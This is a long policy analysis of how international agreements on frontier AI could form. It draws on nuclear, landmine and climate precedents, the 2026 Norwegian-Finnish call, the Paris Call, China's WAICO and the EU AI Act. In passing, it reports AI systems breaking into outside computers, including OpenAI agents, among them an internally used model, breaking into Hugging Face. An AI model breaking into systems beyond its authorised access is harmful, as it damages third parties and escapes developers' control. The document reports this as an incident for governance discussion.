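The test ban succeeded because it covered only tests that other countries could detect, and AI has a rough equivalent. Outsiders may struggle to detect a training run, but anyone can download a published model and test what it can do. The United States and China could agree not to let companies publish models that pass a set threshold for, say, helping to make biological weapons. Each could check the other's compliance without sending inspectors. The rule would restrict China more, because its companies rely more on publishing their models, so China would probably want something in return, such as access to chips. Like the test ban, the rule would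 not restrict development itself.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 1961 the UN General Assembly had unanimously backed an Irish proposal for a treaty to prevent their spread, but little could happen until the United States and the Soviet Union agreed. In 1965 each submitted its own draft. The drafts differed mainly over an American plan for a joint NATO nuclear force, which the Soviet Union thought would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. After the United States dropped that plan, the two countries submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva on 24 August 1967. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

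Other governments then improved the terms. The January 1968 version, largely at Mexico's urging, contained stronger promises of peaceful nuclear technology and an article requiring every party to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. The Assembly endorsed the treaty that June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it entered into force in March 1970.

Under the bargain, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons. The other members promised never to acquire any and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and the promise about disarmament.

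The treaty required little of its two main sponsors, which did not want more nuclear powers and did not have to give up any warheads. Many other states were content to go without the bomb if their neighbours did too, and the allies of each superpower could count on its protection. The United States also used its allies' dependence as leverage, pressing South Korea in the mid-1970s to cancel the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared.

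The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best precedent for bringing in other countries, since two rivals wrote a draft and nearly the whole world joined. It is a poor precedent for the initial agreement between the United States and China, because it let the two rivals keep their own weapons. A similar AI deal would keep other countries from building frontier AI while American and Chinese companies carried on. That could limit the spread of dangerous systems, but it would exempt the companies most likely to build the most dangerous ones.

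### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their own arsenals only in 1972, when the two were roughly equal and could count each other's missile launchers by satellite. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin pledged to hold talks on nuclear risks but made no new arms control agreement, according to EconoTimes.

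China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear weapons. It had around 600 warheads at the start of 2025, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and it argues that those two should cut first. China could apply the same reasoning to any cap on AI that takes effect while it is behind.

China has also broken off talks when relations soured. It suspended several channels with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and nuclear talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. In Shenzhen, Xi raised AI and Taiwan in the same conversation. A two-party agreement is vulnerable to such suspensions because no other members can keep it running during a quarrel. The September summit's emphasis on working-level talks may help a little. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank,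 saw it as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

### A draft treaty for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has worked out what a much deeper deal would look like. It believes that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably lead to human extinction. In its draft of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead the coalition that halts development. People could go on using existing AI applications that are safe. The main terms are:

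- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and smaller runs above 10²² need monitoring.
- Owners must move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared facilities, where the treaty body can check how they use them.
- Governments ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.
- Members keep AI chips from countries that stay outside, and may act against anyone, member or not, who appears to be building superintelligence. In the last resort, that could include force.

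The limit on chips makes the limit on training harder to evade. Sixteen H100s at typical efficiency perform roughly 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a hidden group just under the chip limit would need about five years to reach the training limit. A cheater would have to link many such groups, which is slower and easier to detect.

OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, which it released in 2023, with about twenty times as much computation as the cap would allow. Developers could not train a successor to any leading model, so the leading American and Chinese companies would have to give up the most.

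A fixed cap also weakens as methods improve. At the rate Ho and colleagues cited, a developer in four years could do with 10²⁴ operations what takes 10²⁶ today. MIRI's answer is the ban on research, but that may be the hardest part of its proposal to enforce, because a few people with modest computers can do useful work on algorithms. The ban would also make some scientific publications illegal, which would be hard to reconcile with American protections for free speech.

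The clause on force is the most dangerous. Downs and colleagues would expect a treaty this deep to need severe punishments, and MIRI reasons that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. But an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, and mistaken intelligence could be enough to trigger one. The clause would also let two great powers claim a right to attack smaller countries under a treaty those countries had never signed.

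The draft's commitments are closer in depth to those of the Baruch Plan than to those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since the leading countries would have to restrain themselves. The draft improves on Baruch's plan by making both rivals founders of the system. It still depends on both governments believing that winning the race would be a disaster, and MIRI concedes that the political will does not yet exist.

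As a much smaller next step, Abiri proposes that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. This is close to the exchange on testing that Bessent said he expected, and each country could put the result into its own law without a treaty. This step would slow the leading companies only slightly, so it is more likely to happen than a larger one, but also less likely to be enough.

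### Would it divide the world into haves and have-nots?

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its leaders came to describe the system as nuclear apartheid. The five recognised nuclear powers had promised to negotiate on disarmament, but the world's stock of warheads grew from about 38,000 in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear equipment formed a group that tightened its own export rules outside the treaty, and many developing countries thought this broke the treaty's promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology.

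Governments without frontier AI already suspect that they will be shut out. Pakistan warned at the UN that calls to slow development could amount to "gatekeeping", and a deal that the United States and China negotiated alone would strengthen that suspicion.

The fairness of the complaint depends on the deal. If the two countries kept building frontier AI and denied it to others, they would repeat the inequality of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The stakes would be higher, because a country can prosper without nuclear weapons but may need advanced AI to do so. MIRI's draft would apply the same cap to everyone, but American and Chinese companies would keep the models they had already trained, along with most of the chips and experienced researchers, while poorer countries would give up the chance to catch up.

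The United States and China could offer other countries compensation, such as cheap access to models, a share of computing power, or help with testing. Access to a model that runs in someone else's data centre is easy to grant but also easy to withdraw in a dispute. Computing power on a country's own soil would be more reliable, but it would also be more useful to a government that later decides to break the rules.

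Other countries could bargain for better terms, as Mexico did in 1967, but only if the United States and China need their signatures. For now the two need only a few, mainly from countries that make chips and chipmaking machines or could host large data centres. If the cost of building a given AI system keeps falling, more countries will be able to build it, and Washington and Beijing will have to offer more to bring them in.

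## Could a group of willing states start without both great powers?

In the third route, a coalition of governments starts with one great power or neither, rather than waiting for an offer from Washington and Beijing. Several such groups formed in 2026. Starting is fairly easy because no outsider can veto what they agree. The difficulty is that companies outside these groups build most frontier AI.

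### The Norwegian and Finnish call

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal after AI systems had broken into outside computers that summer. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
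2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and see that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, signed at the launch. Eleven of the countries were European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Moldova. The others were Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

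Four days later the Norwegian government's list had grown to 26 countries, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). France had joined, but Britain, Italy and Poland had not. Stanciuc noted that Japan and India were also missing at the launch, as were the United States and China.

The call is the weakest kind of soft law. Its signatories ask companies for mandatory testing, but only a government can make testing mandatory for every developer, and none of the signatories promised in the text to do so.

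### What followed in Paris

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, at a meeting that produced a longer declaration, the Paris Call. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), Bessent took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

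The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers.

The Paris text is weaker on outside testing than the September call. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements. The parties only recognise the value of sharing information about incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it had no teeth. Including companies probably weakened the text, but it also gave the coalition a promise from several leading American developers,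 which their own government had declined to join.

States are continuing the work in smaller groups. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). After the Paris meeting, the British government repeated that it wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027 (Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026)). Both great powers are members of the G20, so that would be the first real test of whether they will accept a text that other states began.

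### Four summits, four guest lists

The coalitions of 2026 grew out of a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain.

| Summit | What governments signed | Who signed | Who held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China | Neither great power |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement on severe risks | 27 countries and the European Union, including the United States | China |
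| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on spreading AI's benefits | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Neither great power |

The Bletchley signatories saw "substantial risks" in deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, Computer Weekly reported. The UK government highlighted the Seoul statement's more specific concern that frontier AI could help non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons. Companies also made voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit.

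The agenda widened in Paris to include jobs, access and the environment. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and Britain said the summit's text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The United States signed a non-binding declaration at the New Delhi summit, where Kratsios also rejected global governance of AI.

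Bletchley and New Delhi were the only summits where both great powers signed the text, and neither text obliged them to change anything. The Paris statement also required almost nothing, but the United States refused it, mainly because of what it seemed to stand for. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how willing governments are to accept limits.

### China's own organisation

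China's coalition, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), has a headquarters. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, though Caixin Global (2026) describes WAICO as independent of the UN system.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members after eight more states joined. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Iran and 13 African countries. A council will make WAICO's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. The first priority is to help developing countries build AI capacity through training, joint research and better access to the technology. The second is to match countries that have AI products with those that need them, and the third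 is to support the UN's role.

WAICO is a treaty organisation, so it has a firmer legal basis than the Norwegian and Finnish call, but it asks much less of developers. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported that membership would put no unnecessary restrictions on a country's AI development. By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to the business outlet Yicai, but the organisation was still being set up.

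Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa belong to WAICO and also signed the Norwegian and Finnish call. They have no reason to choose between them, since WAICO offers them technology and the safety rules sought in the call would mostly apply to foreign companies. States in both groups could help to join the two later. If the groups ever set conflicting conditions for access to AI, though, these countries would come under pressure to pick one.

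### Building frontier AI together

Some researchers want mid-sized economies to become AI developers themselves. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, argue that events in June 2026 showed why. On 2 June Anthropic gave European bodies, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5, one of the best tools for finding flaws in software. Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Europe had no say in the decision and could not use the model to check its own systems until the department lifted the order on 1 July.

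A country such as Sweden can depend on foreign AI, or limit its use of AI and risk falling behind. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose a third option, in which "bridge powers" pool computing power, energy, researchers and data to train frontier models that they own jointly. A few countries would start, each contributing what it has most of. Sweden could bring low-carbon electricity, for example, and others data centres or specialised data.

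Until recently, a developer had to put all the chips for a training run in one place, and no European site has enough power for the largest runs. Newer methods let data centres in several countries work on the same run, but nobody has yet demonstrated the most attractive of these methods at the largest scale. Nor do they increase the number of chips, and Europe has only about a tenth of the AI computing power operating in the United States. The Paris Peace Forum memo, which Uppsala and six other research institutions developed, counts more than €20 billion of existing and planned public computing capacity in the EU and warns that the chance to catch up is closing.

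A joint laboratory would matter to an agreement because it would give its members a say in how a frontier model is trained and tested, which buyers of American models don't have. Members could adopt strict rules for the laboratory and show that a useful model can be built under them. They would also be less vulnerable if the US government cut off their access to American models for regulating American companies.

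But the laboratory would be another competitor near the frontier, under pressure to cut corners in order to catch up. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would not favour safety by default. Commercial cooperation in Europe already has a competitive purpose. In early December 2026, eight European groups agreed to work together to "win the AI race", according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026).

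### Two ways to move those outside

One of the two main ways a coalition can try to influence states that don't join is to change what counts as acceptable conduct. Members ban a practice, campaigners publicise each case, and banks, suppliers and allied governments start to avoid those who continue. Eventually an outsider may stop because the damage to its reputation outweighs the benefits of the practice. This can work even if the treaty contains no penalties, provided that others can see the practice and outsiders care what those others think.

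The second method is to form a club, which keeps something valuable for its members. In 2015 William Nordhaus tested this idea for the climate, using an economic model that divided the world into 15 regions. A region could join by charging at least a set price for carbon dioxide emissions, and members put the same percentage tariff on all goods from non-members, whatever their carbon content. He tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%.

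Without a tariff, only coalitions that cut emissions very little held together. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 or 3% brought in nearly every region. At $50, it took a tariff of roughly 5% to attract most regions, and at $100 most stayed out even with a tariff of 10%. A tariff that sustains a large club with moderate obligations can therefore be too low to sustain one with strict obligations.

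Members in Nordhaus's model have good reason to impose the tariff they threaten. A modest tariff can benefit a large importer, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep the business. That removes the problem in Barrett's example, where even a small cost to members made the club harder to build. But Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, which looks optimistic after recent trade disputes.

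The same limit on depth would apply to AI. Suppose an American developer earns $5 billion a year in profit from the coalition's markets. It would pay $100 million a year for independent tests to keep that business, but it wouldn't accept a cap on its models that would cost it $20 billion in profit elsewhere.

### What could an AI coalition withhold?

Market access is what the governments in these coalitions control most directly. The European Union alone has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, and American developers want to sell to them. But a country that shuts out the best models also hurts its own companies, and the order of June 2026 shows that the US government can cut off the supply first. The threat of losing market access is weaker still against Chinese developers who publish their models.

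Chip-making equipment looks like a much stronger source of leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and it depends on German mirrors and lasers. Japan supplies other essential machines and chemicals. The Netherlands signed both the September and November texts, Germany signed the September text, and Japan signed the November text.

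This leverage would be hard to use on either great power. The Dutch government already keeps ASML's most advanced machines from China, so it can't threaten to withhold them. It could offer to sell them in return for restraint, but Washington would object strongly. Equipment controls would affect the United States mostly through TSMC in Taiwan, which relies on American protection. ASML's machines also contain American parts. And developers could keep using the chips they already own, so a halt in supplies would slow them only gradually.

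Energy gives members some influence. Norway and Canada have plentiful hydropower, and the United Arab Emirates is building very large data centres with American partners. A host government can require the operator of any data centre on its soil to report what it is used for, or to let inspectors in. These rules cover only the computing power that developers choose to put there, and developers could go elsewhere if the conditions were too strict.

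Skilled people are the hardest resource to withhold, because few democracies would stop them from leaving. Many leading AI researchers come from countries other than the two great powers. A joint laboratory with good pay and interesting work might bring some of them home, though it would have to compete with the richest companies in the industry.

An AI coalition could probably make testing, reporting and inspection a condition of doing business with its members. Threatening a great power's whole AI industry would be far more dangerous, especially for countries that rely on the United States for their defence, as most of the European signatories do.

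### Landmines, 1997

The best-known success of a coalition without the great powers is the treaty against anti-personnel mines. In May 1996 states finished revising the mine rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but they agreed to only modest restrictions because decisions required consensus. The other obvious forum, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, also worked by consensus. In October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a meeting in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban.

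Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines ran the talks, and only states that accepted that aim were full participants. At the last conference, in Oslo in September 1997, two thirds of the states present could adopt a decision. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for Korea. The other states refused, and the United States did not sign. Three months later, 122 states signed a treaty that allowed no reservations, and it entered into force in March 1999.

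The coalition chose a stricter treaty over the participation of the United States, Russia and China, and much of the world still changed its behaviour. Members, including former producers such as Italy and France, destroyed more than 50 million stored mines. Legal trade in mines almost disappeared, even among states outside the treaty. The United States had already stopped exporting mines in 1992, before the treaty, but for decades afterwards it used almost none and paid for a great deal of mine clearance abroad. China also stayed out, but cut its stocks heavily.

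Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. Not all of the decline was due to the treaty, since several wars ended and some governments had already begun to give up mines. But production and trade also fell steadily among states with no legal duty to stop, which is about what we would expect if the ban had changed what they thought acceptable.

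The change was reversible. Russia laid mines on an enormous scale after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the United States sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines in 2024. Casualties passed 6,000 that year. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia, and they argued that they could not give up a weapon that Russia would use against them. Ukraine announced it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

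Three of the five states that left the mine ban, Finland, Estonia and Latvia, signed the call for control of frontier AI within a year of leaving. The two decisions are consistent, but the departures show that there are limits to what a coalition's members will commit to when their main rival has not joined. These states accepted the mine ban while they felt safe and left when they no longer did, although Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

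### The nuclear ban, 2017

Campaigners against nuclear weapons copied the method. Three conferences in 2013 and 2014 shifted attention from military balance to what the weapons do to people. The General Assembly then opened negotiations that no single state could block, and in July 2017 states adopted a treaty that bans possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. The Netherlands, the one NATO member present, cast the only vote against it. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, and by late 2025 more than 70 states had joined.

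No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and none has given up a warhead because of it. As evidence of its influence, supporters cite some banks and pension funds that have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, and the G20 leaders' 2022 declaration that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". Russia's threats over Ukraine might have led to that declaration without the treaty. A norm may take decades to form, but so far the treaty has had little visible effect on nuclear-armed states.

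Nuclear weapons matter far more to their owners than mines do. Retired American generals argued in 1996 that their army could do without anti-personnel mines, but no nuclear-armed government sees its arsenal that way. The mine ban required many of its members to give up mines they had, while nearly all the members of the nuclear ban had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons.

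A coalition that tried to stop frontier development would look more like the nuclear ban, because the great powers see advanced AI as central to their strength and hardly any of the coalition's members would have frontier AI to give up.

A narrower rule, requiring developers to have powerful models independently tested before release and to report serious accidents, would have better chances. Releasing a model without independent tests is visible, and a developer loses little by giving up the practice. Failing to report a serious accident is easy to condemn once it is discovered. Banks, insurers and corporate customers could put pressure on a developer that broke either requirement, but they could not do the same to a government with nuclear weapons. Several of the companies concerned have already signed the Paris Call, so its members could begin by holding those companies to what they signed.

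Mid-sized economies would have more to offer if they built a frontier model together, because they would then be giving something up by showing restraint, which could encourage others to do the same. They would also have to decide, as Finland did with land mines, whether to keep a rule that a stronger rival ignores.

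## Could a regional law spread to the rest of the world?

The European Union's AI Act already binds foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, whether or not their governments agree. It is the only one of the six starting points that places enforceable duties on frontier developers from several countries. But it covers only the European market, and earlier European rules had very different results abroad. More than 150 countries now have data privacy laws, many modelled on Europe's, while a European charge on foreign airlines' emissions lasted less than a year.

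### How a law spreads

A company that must follow a strict rule in one large market may follow it everywhere, because making two versions of a product costs more than making one. Other governments may copy the law, which saves them work and suits exporters who already comply with it. The states of a region may also write a treaty and let other countries join.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the first two processes the Brussels effect in 2012. By her account, companies apply a European rule worldwide only if five conditions hold:

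- The European market is too large to give up.
- The regulator has the expertise and the powers to enforce the rule.
- The rule is stricter than other countries' rules.
- Its target can't easily move. Consumers stay where they live, but an investor can take money elsewhere.
- The company can't separate its European business from the rest, or would find it too expensive.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied this account to the AI Act while it was still a draft, with particular attention to the last condition. If a rule forces a developer to change a product early in development, selling two versions requires two parallel sets of software, so a single strict version looks attractive. But a developer that only has to add a notice at the end can show it to Europeans alone.

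Siegmann and Anderljung expected large American companies to follow the draft EU AI Act worldwide for some of the systems it called high-risk, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. High-risk systems made up an estimated 5 to 15% of the EU's AI market, and the Commission thought the rules would add at most 6 to 10% to the cost of developing them. Siegmann and Anderljung thought worldwide compliance was less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. They also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, and thought China more likely to do so than the United States.

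Nobody can check the main forecast yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules on frontier models took effect on time, but the Commission's draft of April 2021 did not contain them, and Siegmann and Anderljung noted only that lawmakers might add some.

### What the Act requires of frontier developers

Lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, more than four years after the Commission proposed the Act. *Generally Speaking* (2025), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists a provider's basic duties, which are to document what its model can do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from some of these duties.

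The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a "systemic risk". Secure Privacy, a compliance company, estimates that 5 to 15 providers worldwide have models above this threshold. They must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of finding that a model meets the threshold, but can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, a power similar to the adjustment procedure of the Montreal Protocol.

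A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Signing is voluntary and gives providers a simpler way to show that they comply. The chapter on safety and security covers cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept, usually bring in outside evaluators, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

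OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign and said the code went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, published in August 2025. The Act still binds companies that didn't sign, but they must find their own way to prove compliance.

The code adds less to existing company practice than it appears to, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had similar safety frameworks and its drafters built on them. The biggest change is that a public authority can now question a company and punish it for breaking its commitments.

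### Can Brussels enforce it?

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and restrict sales. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

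The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter reports no fine or recall.

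Regulatory capacity looks like the weakest of Bradford's conditions. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to the business outlet Yicai. Three safety groups and several researchers objected in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

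Other parts of the Act have been delayed. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. Yicai also reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be its contact point. The University of Exeter's *EU's AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* describes the changes as a "partial retreat". They have so far left the duties for frontier models alone, and the same amendments added a ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. But foreign governments that were thinking of copying the Act have seen the EU delay parts of it.

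### Can a developer stay out of Europe?

A developer that dislikes the rules could withhold its model from the region. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* looked at 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all, as did 7% in Britain. Regulation seemed to be the main cause of 56 of the 68 cases across both.

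Data protection law caused most of the delays, especially its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, though the data end before the Commission could impose fines. Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model reached Europe late.

Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies. In 2025 it released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of delaying products to make a political point. They may be right in some cases, but the overall pattern suggests that the EU market is too valuable for companies to leave for long.

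The Act applies to any provider that makes a model available on the European market, free or paid, wherever the model was trained. Freshfields, a law firm, lists online access, cloud services and phone apps among the ways of making a model available. The copyright duty also applies wherever the training took place. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider*, a guide from another law firm, advises American providers who want to stay outside the Act to exclude European use in their contracts. If another company builds such a model into a product for Europe, that company takes on the provider's duties, although it may know little about how the model was made.

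The fifth condition works differently for training and for use. A developer can easily switch off a feature for European users, but it won't train a second frontier model for them. The model it tests for the Commission is also the one it sells in Brazil. So duties on training and testing should spread fairly well, but duties on how people may use a system should spread much less. This helps anyone who wants the Act to start a wider agreement on frontier AI.

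One country's rule can affect users worldwide if a company cannot separate its customers. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. This example involves a national order from Washington, however, rather than a regional law.

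The larger gap concerns models that a company never sells. Weil reads the Act as generally excluding models that a company uses only internally, unless they are essential to a product or service or affect people's rights. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, gives arguments on both sides and finds the exemption for scientific research and development especially complex. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts in-house models, and points out that a model OpenAI used only internally had the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

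If the narrow reading prevails, a developer could keep its most capable system in California and use it to build the next one, with no obligations under European law until it sold a product in Europe. The threat of losing access to the European market puts little pressure on a developer that earns more from using a system than from selling it.

### Would other governments copy it?

Data protection is the strongest precedent for countries copying a regional law. An EU directive of 1995 barred companies from sending Europeans' personal data to countries without adequate protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, kept that rule and added fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 162 countries with data privacy laws in early 2023. China's 2021 law borrows much from the GDPR, though it does little to restrain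 the state. The United States still has no general data privacy law at the federal level, but about 20 states have their own.

Companies responded to the GDPR in different ways. Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to consumers everywhere. Facebook, whose business depended more on personal data, moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion non-European users from its Irish subsidiary to its American parent so that the GDPR would not cover them.

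The rule on data transfers gave other governments a reason to change their laws. Japan added protections for European data and in 2019 won a decision that let data flow freely. Europe's highest court struck down the arrangements for sending data to the United States in 2015 and again in 2020, because American intelligence agencies had too much access to it. In 2022 President Joe Biden limited that access somewhat and created a court to hear Europeans' complaints, a rare case of a foreign law changing how a great power's intelligence agencies work.

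Under the AI Act, a country loses nothing by not having an AI law, because each provider's access to the EU market depends on that provider's compliance. That leaves governments with weaker reasons to copy the Act, such as convenience and reputation.

The results so far are mixed. Like the European law, South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" systems and the largest models, but its highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. In December 2025, Vietnam passed a law based on levels of risk. The Brazilian Senate approved a similar bill in 2024. But Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, Japan chose a law without penalties in May 2025, and Colorado postponed its own law on high-risk AI.

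American states have come closest to matching Europe's rules for frontier developers. California and New York have passed similar laws, and Illinois lawmakers sent a bill to their governor in 2026, according to sources collected in *How Wide is the Atlantic* (Charumbira, 2026). These measures are hard to attribute to European influence, because the state laws and the European code both draw on safety frameworks that the companies had written themselves.

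Even the successful precedent was slow. Greenleaf made his count 28 years after the directive.

### A European treaty on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty that any country may join. Its members negotiated the treaty with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. When the first states signed in September 2024, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wrote that the AI Act "goes global", Eunews reported.

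The Council of Europe's treaty (2024) falls well short of that. Its parties must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply its principles to public authorities and companies working for them, but for other companies each state may instead take "other appropriate measures". Governments need not apply the treaty where national security is at stake, and it does not cover defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would therefore mostly not apply to a frontier model in development.

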